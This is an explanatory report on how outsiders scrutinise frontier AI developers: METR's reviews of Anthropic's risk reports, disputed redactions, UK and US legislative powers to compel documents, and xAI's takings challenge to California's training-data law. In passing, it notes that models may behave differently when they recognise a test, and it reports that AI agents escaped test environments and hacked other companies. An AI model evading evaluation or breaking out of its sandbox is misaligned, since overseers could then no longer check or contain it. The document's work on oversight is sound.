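METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude on far weaker terms. It was bound by non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it asked people not to describe this work as audits.

By October 2025, METR could publish a detailed critique. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions, and an internal review by a team of its staff who had looked for weaknesses in it. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm, but could not publish the answers.

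Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions by four tests:

- how much they covered;
- whether the stated reasons were sound;
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were small and were marked in the public version. They hid details of how Anthropic filtered data and trained its models, what changed between generations and how far its internal research had progressed. METR found them justified on balance but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the hidden information about differences between models, and the company added some of it. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version raised nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed its text. METR conceded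 that a developer could probably game such a review deliberately.

In March 2026 METR published a review of the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, again after reading an unredacted version. It agreed that the risk was very low but doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch all misbehaviour, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that was open to everyone, unlike the company's tests.

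In its May 2026 review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its employees used the model and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and badly framed. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's case alone.

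Anthropic's report summarised the survey and other internal evidence without publishing them, so this time METR had no marked redactions to judge. METR noted in an updated version of its review that it had not assessed whether leaving them out was appropriate. If a company leaves evidence out of a document from the start, it has nothing to redact, so a rule about redactions misses much of what it withholds.

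The same month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR tested internal models and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could be published, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

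METR could not say that of the November assessment. By then, Anthropic had opened far more of its research to outsiders than a year earlier, and it was least willing to publish the most informative records.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report, which is 186 pages long and covers February to July, on 14 August 2026. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the ceiling of its best tests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems.

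In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This factor was relative to how fast the work would go without AI, whereas METR's headline estimate in November compared two periods. METR also received a private version, which Brinsa compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

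METR worked out from the private report's numbers that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. In its view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, and it differed far less from the private report than the CIA's briefings did from its cables. But the wording hid how close the estimate was to two, and only someone with both versions could have noticed.

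The line mattered because Anthropic's safety framework, its written policy on testing for and limiting severe risks, includes a threshold for the acceleration of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

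### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic planned its share offering for later in November, and Chan and Huamani wrote that it could become the biggest ever. An offering adds a second source of disclosure, because federal law sets what a company must tell investors, regardless of what it has agreed with an evaluator.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to offer shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The company must describe its business, provide audited accounts, and explain the main risks and any known trends reasonably likely to affect its results. It must also add any other material information needed to keep the required statements from misleading readers. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined a fact as material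 if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

SEC staff can question the filing and ask the company for supporting documents, and the SEC can block the sale if the filing is misleading. Investors can sue over a false statement or a material omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too unless they investigated with reasonable care. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to five years in prison.

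These rules also apply to expectations about future models. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. Congress has given companies some protection for forecasts, but not for those made in an initial public offering.

However, the law does not require a company to publish everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that silence breaches the SEC's main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. The rules for registration statements are stricter, but they still allow a company to disclose a risk without disclosing the methods behind it. A company can also black out immaterial parts of the contracts it files if it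 normally keeps those parts private.

A developer could therefore tell investors that it had crossed a threshold in its safety framework and keep the underlying measurements secret. The public would then have a conclusion that investors could sue over, which METR's agreement did not provide, but no way to check it. The legal test also concerns what matters to someone buying shares, so a developer must disclose a danger that falls mainly on other people only if it could affect the company's business or stock value. A developer that never sells shares to the public does not have to file at all.

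### Whether METR can hold Anthropic to account

In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too little independence and too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the legal standards for accountants.

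METR's conflict-of-interest policy, published on its website, is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard, since no company can stop its income by ending a contract. But its donors may have their own stakes in AI companies, and it cannot do this kind of assessment without the company's data and cooperation. Disclosure lets readers discount a favorable verdict. In this case, METR's findings, particularly on the August report, were unwelcome enough that deference does not obviously explain them.

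The objection about staffing is harder to answer. The Senate committee's staff spent almost four years on the CIA's records, while METR had about two and a half people for eleven weeks and relied on Anthropic's employees to explain the numbers. METR's new funding could pay for larger teams. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Other researchers cannot repeat an analysis of data they have never seen. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued for public evidence before the assessment came out.

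Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have statutory powers to examine a bank's records, and the bank cannot make them leave, whereas Anthropic can refuse METR a document or end the arrangement. Amodei's public promise and METR's right to report redactions both discourage Anthropic from doing so, because people would notice, but neither would get METR a document that Anthropic withheld.

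Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the full report and the company's other evidence.

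## The UK Parliament's request for the unredacted report

Three weeks after METR published its assessment, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the evidence the company had removed from that assessment. The committee is a select committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises one government department and its policies. The Labour MP Liam Byrne chairs it, and its eleven members come from three parties. Parliament funds the committee, and ministers cannot dismiss its members.

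The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began a long inquiry into AI with a hearing on 13 October 2026. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns, and MPs then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee had invited the companies to appear (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). On 18 November the MPs published their first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI safety, including the lack of any legal power to obtain access to models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims.

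### The letters

Byrne wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, on 27 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, he asked her to explain the basis for each redaction by 4 December and, by the same date, to provide either the unredacted report or some other access to the missing material. Besides the analysis of bottlenecks, the omissions Faisal lists include indicators of progress in algorithms and projections of future models' results. This material is relevant to whether the acceleration will continue, which past benchmark scores cannot settle.

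Byrne also raised the redactions with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, at a hearing on 30 November, and published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham had just proposed four principles for AI, including that independent experts, perhaps working inside the labs, should check whether developers manage risks effectively. Byrne asked whether the labs would accept such principles when Anthropic had just redacted an evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that he had spoken directly to the leading labs, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought governments needed to intervene.

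Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company could provide neither the unredacted report nor the omitted information, because the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White gave this reason for the redactions as a whole, without addressing them individually. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious. White acknowledged that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described this as a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

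Byrne replied the same day under the same title (2026) and asked for a copy on a confidential basis by 11 December. The request was still open on 5 December.

### Secrecy from the public and secrecy from Parliament

Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that MPs must see the evidence to judge the risks facing their constituents. A company can show a document to a committee without publishing it, and if the committee keeps it confidential, rival developers cannot use it to speed up their work. Byrne summarised White's objection as one about information "disclosed publicly", but White had not said "publicly" and had refused to give the material to the committee at all.

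Anthropic had already let METR's researchers read the material, so it cannot argue that no outsider may see it. But it has a contract with METR and would have no similar legal control over MPs. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, so Anthropic could not sue the committee for breach of confidence if it published the report, or ask a British judge to stop publication. A member who leaked the report would commit a contempt of the House, but only the House could punish that, and a majority of the committee could later vote to publish.

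British banking offers a precedent for both the hope that MPs can have a confidential report checked without publishing it and the fear that they will publish it anyway. In 2017 the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, held a confidential report by outside consultants on how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The Commons Treasury Committee had a barrister, Andrew Green, read the whole report and advise independently on whether the regulator's public summary was fair, which kept the text confidential. In February 2018 the committee obtained the report and published it in full.

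Sharing the unredacted report also carries practical risks. MPs do not undergo security vetting before they join a select committee, and in 2017 attackers broke into dozens of parliamentary email accounts that had weak passwords. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, so forecasts of its future models could move its share price. A company that gives its secrets to one legislature will find it harder to refuse the next. Because trade secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it, Anthropic's lawyers might hesitate to give secrets voluntarily to readers the company could not sue.

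These objections justify strict conditions better than a flat refusal. Anthropic could let a few members read the report in its London office without taking copies, or let an adviser with technical training read it for them. An adviser would probably be more useful than the document alone, because METR's own researchers were unsure what some of the redacted evidence meant. MPs could add to METR's work by providing a judgement, from people Anthropic did not choose, on whether the redactions were necessary.

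Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. The refusal alone does not justify that inference, since secrecy about methods is also consistent with Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Byrne had first requested an explanation of each redaction, which might have shown which motive applied. For example, it might have shown whether a passage described a training technique that could help a rival or the company's own doubts, which might only embarrass it.

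### What a select committee can compel

Under Standing Order No. 152 of the House of Commons, departmental select committees may "send for persons, papers and records". They normally start with an invitation or a request. If someone refuses, the committee can vote to issue a formal order, which the Serjeant at Arms, who enforces the House's orders, can deliver. A person who still refuses may be in contempt, but the committee cannot impose a penalty itself and has to report the matter to the whole House.

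The House has weak penalties. It last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, and few lawyers expect it to try either again. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had directed the main campaign for leaving the European Union, refused to give evidence to a committee investigating disinformation, even after the House ordered him to. The Commons formally admonished him in April 2019, and in July he became the prime minister's chief adviser. In 2022 the Commons Committee of Privileges recommended that Parliament make it a crime to ignore a committee's summons without a reasonable excuse.

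Companies that operate in Britain usually cooperate anyway, because a public refusal is embarrassing and they want good relations with lawmakers. Byrne's two letters were requests, so as of early December the committee had not yet used its power to issue orders.

A committee also cannot compel a person outside the United Kingdom to comply with an order, and foreign courts do not enforce its summonses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, repeatedly declined to appear before the disinformation inquiry in 2018, and the MPs could do little more than say they would summon him if he entered the country. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

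The committee could order White, who runs Anthropic's British business, to attend and bring any relevant papers. But White signed the refusal for Anthropic PBC, the American parent company, and a regional manager may not have access to records of training runs in California. If the parent company kept the report from its British staff, the committee could not get it, though it could question the staff in public, report the refusal to the House and recommend new laws.

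### The Six4Three documents

The disinformation inquiry did once obtain an American company's secrets by compulsion, when it made a visitor from Six4Three hand over internal Facebook emails. Six4Three was a small American firm whose app searched Facebook users' photographs for pictures of people in swimwear. Facebook cut off the data the app relied on, and Six4Three sued in California. Six4Three obtained copies of the emails through the lawsuit, and the court sealed them.

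In November 2018 Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, came to London on business. Damian Collins, the Conservative MP who chaired the inquiry, learned of the visit and had the committee order Kramer to produce the emails. When Kramer did not comply, the Serjeant at Arms sent an official to his hotel. The official escorted him to Parliament, where MPs warned him that he risked a fine or imprisonment. Kramer copied files to a USB stick and handed it over.

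Facebook asked the committee to return the documents unread, but Collins published about 250 pages of them on 5 December 2018. They showed that Facebook had let selected companies keep access to data about users' friends after cutting off other developers. Facebook said Six4Three had chosen the documents to give a misleading picture. Parliamentary privilege protected the MPs, but it did not protect Kramer in California, where the judge rebuked Six4Three for breaching the seal and ordered a forensic examination of its devices.

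The method worked because Kramer was in London, had access to the documents and took the threat of prison seriously. He was also Facebook's opponent in court, so he had less reason than a Facebook employee to protect its secrets. The Business Committee could try the same approach with a visitor from Anthropic's headquarters or from METR, which wrote the unredacted report. Both organisations can avoid this by sending people who do not carry the file or have remote access to it. The episode also gives Anthropic a reason to distrust a promise of confidentiality, since a Commons committee published documents that a foreign court had ordered kept secret.

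### How Parliament sees state secrets

Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has a right to secret information from Britain's own intelligence agencies. Its nine members come from both Houses. The prime minister nominates candidates after consulting the leader of the opposition, each House appoints its own members, and the members choose their chair. Ministers cannot be members. The Official Secrets Act binds the members, and vetted staff handle the papers on secure premises.

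When the committee asks MI5, MI6 or GCHQ for information, the head of the agency must provide it unless a minister vetoes the disclosure. The minister can do so if the information is sensitive, for example because it could identify a source or an operational method, and national security requires withholding it. The minister can also veto disclosure if they would consider it improper to give the information to an ordinary select committee. Before 2013, agency heads could themselves refuse to hand over sensitive information. Parliament gave that decision to ministers, who must answer for it in the House.

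Before publishing a report, the committee must send it to the prime minister and remove any passage that the prime minister, after consulting the committee, considers harmful to the agencies' work. The published report must state whether the committee has removed anything. METR's agreement similarly allowed it to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions.

Governments have used this control to slow or narrow the committee's work. In 2018 the committee ended its inquiry into British involvement in the mistreatment of detainees because the government had restricted which intelligence officers it could question. Boris Johnson did not clear the committee's report on Russian interference before the December 2019 general election, and it appeared only in July 2020. Unlike the US Senate committee, the committee has no procedure for publishing over the executive's objection.

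Even so, an intelligence agency cannot lawfully refuse on its own authority, as Anthropic did on 4 December. A minister has to decide, on grounds set out in a statute. Nobody has that role for Anthropic's secrets, so the company judges its own claim. The Intelligence and Security Committee could not fill this gap under its present powers, because its right to information covers agencies and government departments, not private companies. Its arrangements for secure premises and vetted staff could still be a model for a committee that needed to read a developer's records.

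### Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute

In the letter, White pointed to Anthropic's work with the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Several of the practical objections to sharing secrets with MPs do not apply to AISI, because it has technical staff and secure systems that a select committee lacks, but it too depends on companies' consent.

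In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the decision caused fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham about the report in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. No British law obliged Anthropic to submit the model.

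An earlier Commons committee had already found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the AI summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the government to name the developers that had refused. Ministers have since been reluctant to say which developers cooperate. Asked in January 2026 whether AISI had received early access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, the AI minister replied that the government did not give a running commentary on testing (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In March an MP asked what measurable results the government had agreed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan's answer, *Artificial Intelligence: Procurement* (2026), referred the MP to the memoranda of understanding that the government had signed with the companies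 to support cooperation.

On 3 December a Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, told the Commons that AISI had a strong relationship with Anthropic and continued to test the most capable models before deployment. The exchange (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026) does not establish that AISI tests every such model. The September report and Elmore's answer can both be true, because a developer may submit one model and hold back another. There is no duty to submit models or publish refusals, so Parliament learns of a gap only when a company or a journalist reveals it.

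The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee drew the same conclusion about voluntary cooperation, noting that AISI is not a regulator and that goodwill does not guarantee early access to models or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. A British statute could make access, including access to a developer's records, a condition of selling a model in Britain. The requirement would apply to American companies that sell there, even though they are based abroad.

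### What a congressional subpoena could reach

Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco and METR is in Berkeley, so distance would not stop a US congressional committee from demanding the unredacted report from either of them. A subpoena could also cover the underlying data, internal forecasts and the private version of the August risk report, and could require Amodei to testify under oath. METR's promise of confidentiality to Anthropic would not excuse METR from complying, because a private contract cannot override a subpoena.

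The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that either house of Congress can compel private citizens to provide information it needs to legislate. But it held in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress may not expose people's affairs merely for the sake of exposure. Questions must also be relevant to the inquiry, and witnesses keep their constitutional rights, including the right not to incriminate themselves. A committee considering laws on automated AI research could easily show why it wanted METR's evidence.

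Trade secrecy is not a defence against a congressional subpoena, because no statute exempts trade secrets and committees decide for themselves whether to respect confidentiality claims that would carry weight in court. In *Exxon v. FTC* (1978), a case about companies' confidential records held by a federal agency, the appeals court in Washington said that judges must presume congressional committees will handle such material responsibly. In practice, a company's lawyers negotiate over what staff may copy and who may read it, and a committee can take evidence in closed session. But the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from lawsuits over what they disclose in their legislative work, so Anthropic would have as little legal protection against publication as it has in Britain.

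If a company ignores a congressional subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. The crime carries up to a year in prison, though prosecutors may decline to bring charges. Congress can also ask a court to order compliance, and a person who defies that order is in contempt of court.

The Senate used the second route against Backpage, a classified advertising website that senators suspected of helping sex traffickers. Senate investigators issued their first subpoena in the summer of 2015, but Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, refused to produce internal documents about how staff screened advertisements. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered Ferrer to comply that August. In January 2017, the investigators used the company's records to show that it had edited advertisements to hide signs of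 crime. An AI developer that resisted for as long could release several models before Congress read the evidence about the first.

Political will is the larger uncertainty. In August 2026, 51 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They called for hearings, but a letter from individual members has no legal force. To issue a subpoena, a committee must vote for it or have delegated the power to its chair.

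Calls for Congress to use that power followed METR's assessment in November. Before Byrne wrote to Anthropic, Piper had proposed subpoenaing the company. Mowshowitz backed the proposal on 9 November. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposed a committee of both houses to address the danger of automated AI research. Both houses would have to agree to create the committee, and it could issue subpoenas only if they gave it that authority.

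## xAI's lawsuit against California over training-data disclosure

Byrne's committee asked to read one company's secrets in confidence. California went further and ordered AI developers to publish facts about their training data. Publishing a trade secret permanently destroys it, and the US Constitution limits a government's power to destroy private property in this way. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, sued California in federal court to enforce that limit.

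### What AB 2013 requires

California enacted Assembly Bill 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Before a developer offers a generative AI system to Californians, it must post a "high-level summary" of the system's training data on its website. The duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022 and applies again whenever an update materially changes how a system performs. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the text, which requires a developer to state:

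- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether it bought or licensed them;
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types;
- whether they include personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material under copyright, trademark or patent;
- whether it cleaned or modified the data, and why;
- when it collected the data and when it first used them;
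- whether it used synthetic data, which a developer generates artificially from real examples.

The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for trade secrets, whereas frontier-safety laws let developers redact them. It also sets no penalty. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a state legislative committee expected enforcement under California's general unfair competition law.

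How much a developer must disclose depends largely on the meaning of "high-level", which the statute does not define. OpenAI's summary lists broad sources, such as public material, data from partners and users, and synthetic data. An illustrator could not learn from such a summary whether a developer had used a particular drawing.

### What xAI claimed

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company made three constitutional objections: the law took its property without payment, forced it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow. A taking is government seizure or destruction of private property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay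 "just compensation" for it.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) identified three kinds of secret: the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning them. A rival that learned the sources could acquire the same data. One that knew the sizes could look for gaps in its own collection, and the cleaning methods would reveal which data xAI found most useful. To show that it took reasonable measures to protect this information, xAI described its confidentiality agreements, its security tests, and a system that gives employees access only to the datasets they need, for a limited time.

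xAI also argued that the public would gain little. Consumers want to know how well a model performs, it said, and only competitors have the expertise to use details of its training data. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, disagreed. Collection dates can warn users that a model's answers may be out of date. Researchers can use the sources to look for bias, or to judge whether a model did well on a test because it had trained on the questions. Hattingh conceded that a regulator reading the information privately could serve some of these purposes.

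xAI had already posted a general summary of its training data that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. Its property claim therefore rested on its fear that California would find the summary inadequate and demand more.

### Why the judge refused an injunction

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. The judge wrote that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Training data could be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown that its own was distinctive in any way, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026).

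xAI's motion illustrates the problem. To explain why sources matter, the company described how a developer might gain an advantage by training on legal texts from less obvious websites, but it did not say that xAI had done so. A company in this position can ask to show a judge the details under seal, as litigants in trade secret cases often do.

The distinction between a general fact and a usable method also counted against xAI. Before the ruling, Hattingh had suggested that a developer could say it filters its data without revealing a new rule for choosing what to keep, which is the only part that would help a rival copy the result.

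On the speech claim, Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely than political or artistic speech. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* emphasises that he did not rule that the law was constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports, and argued that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what to collect. California replied that xAI still had not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported the state in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

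At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court is considering only whether xAI should have temporary relief, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case in the meantime. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force.

### When publication counts as a taking

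American courts have two ways of deciding whether a regulation takes property. Some regulations are takings automatically, or "per se", because the government appropriates the property or removes all its economic value. Courts assess the rest under a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let the city stop the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it. A court using this test weighs three factors:

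- how much economic value the owner loses;
- how far the regulation upsets the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning what the owner could fairly count on when putting money into the property;
- the character of the government's action, including its public purpose and whether it resembles an outright seizure.

The factors have no fixed weights, which makes results hard to predict.

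xAI argued both theories. For the first, it relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by making farms admit union organisers. The farms had lost their right to keep people out. xAI said a law that forces publication removes the same right from the owner of a secret, and that nothing of the property then remains.

The Ninth Circuit had already rejected a similar argument in a case about drug prices. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report the costs and profits behind large price increases. The state normally withholds anything they label a trade secret but may publish it if the public interest requires. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, Koh (2025) wrote for the court that the *Penn Central* test governed the manufacturers' claim, and that none of its factors supported striking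 down the publication power before the state had used it. By December 2023 manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, according to their trade association, and Oregon had published none of them.

xAI tried to distinguish the Oregon law because officials there decide case by case whether the public needs the information, while AB 2013 requires publication from everyone. That difference may help xAI on the third *Penn Central* factor. It does little for the claim that forced publication is always a taking.

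The Supreme Court may revisit the issue. In their petition, the manufacturers ask whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have any reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*). On 22 June 2026 the justices asked for the federal government's view, which Morgan (2026) says they do in only about a dozen cases a term.

### Pesticide data and the promise of secrecy

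The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto made pesticides, which no company could sell without registering them with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Registration required data on health, safety and environmental effects, and Monsanto said it had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. Monsanto sued after Congress, in 1978, allowed the EPA to use one company's data when considering a rival's application and to publish much of the health and safety data.

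The Supreme Court first held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. Monsanto's data, though intangible, were property under the law of Missouri, where the company was based. The data were valuable because Monsanto had the right to exclude others from them, and it would lose that right once the government disclosed the data to others.

The Court then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over. That depended on when it did so, because Congress had changed the rules twice.

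| When Monsanto filed the data | What the law said about secrecy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee that the agency would keep the data secret or not use them for other applicants | No taking |
| From 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency could not disclose data that the company had marked as trade secrets, or use them for a rival without its consent | A taking, unless the company received full compensation |
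| From 1 October 1978 | The statute explained when the agency could use or publish the data | No taking |

For the last group, Monsanto knew the terms and filed anyway because it wanted permission to sell its products. Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* quotes the Court's conclusion that such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking" if the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. For the first group, the absence of a promise was enough to defeat Monsanto's claim, partly because the public and the government had long paid close attention to pesticides. Only the explicit guarantee of 1972 gave Monsanto a constitutionally protected expectation.

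The Court did not strike down the statute, even for data filed under that guarantee, because the Takings Clause allows the government to take property for public use if it pays. A rival that relied on Monsanto's data normally had to compensate Monsanto, and an arbitrator set the amount if they could not agree. If that payment fell short, Monsanto could sue the federal government for the rest.

Monsanto also argued that the law served its competitors rather than the public. The Court answered that sparing companies from repeating the same research was a public purpose, even if later applicants gained most directly. This reasoning weakens xAI's claim that AB 2013 lacks a valid public purpose because it would benefit rivals.

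According to a footnote in *Monsanto*, if customers stop buying a product because published data reveal that it is harmful, the company cannot claim the lost sales as a taking of its trade secret. It can claim only for the loss of an advantage over competitors. A law that makes developers publish alarming test results is therefore easier to defend against a takings claim than one that makes them publish the method behind those results.

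### Cigarette ingredients

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) concerned a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the ingredients in each brand. The state did not promise to keep the lists secret, and it offered the companies no payment. Officials could publish the lists if they concluded that doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies said competitors would use the lists to copy their recipes.

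The federal appeals court in Boston struck down the disclosure requirements two to one, but the judges in the majority gave different reasons. According to Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, one reasoned that publication completely destroyed the property and was therefore a per se taking. The other thought this rule should apply only to land, and reached the same result under the *Penn Central* test.

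Under the *Penn Central* analysis, the companies could lose a great deal because the lists would make their recipes much easier to reverse engineer. They could expect secrecy even without a promise, since American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients confidential. The public-health purpose was legitimate, but the statute let the state destroy a valuable secret for only a possible benefit.

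Musser knows of no case other than *Reilly* in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets. *Reilly* does not bind the Ninth Circuit, and because the two judges disagreed, it gives xAI only limited support for its per se theory. The case would be more useful to a company that could prove what it would lose from publication.

### A test for dangerous capabilities

Suppose a developer spends $30 million on a test that shows within a day, rather than the month older tests take, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The test depends on a simple idea that a rival could copy from a short description. Suppose a state then orders developers to publish their testing methods in full. Hattingh (2025) uses a similar example in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* to show that a developer sometimes can't describe a method usefully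 without giving it away.

The test is probably a trade secret, because it lets its owner release models sooner than competitors can. If a court follows the Ninth Circuit and applies *Penn Central*, the economic factor favours the developer, which could keep using the test but would lose its head start. The loss may be less than $30 million, however. If competitors would have found the same idea in six months, the developer would lose six months of advantage through publication.

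The developer's expectations depend on the law in force when it invested. If the law allowed it to redact trade secrets, it could argue that the state had encouraged it to rely on secrecy. That argument would be weak if the law warned that testing methods might become public. The case would be harder to decide if the law was silent. *Reilly* allows an expectation to arise from a tradition of secrecy, but *Monsanto* found no such expectation for the data filed before 1972. AI developers also cannot point to a tradition as old as the tobacco companies'.

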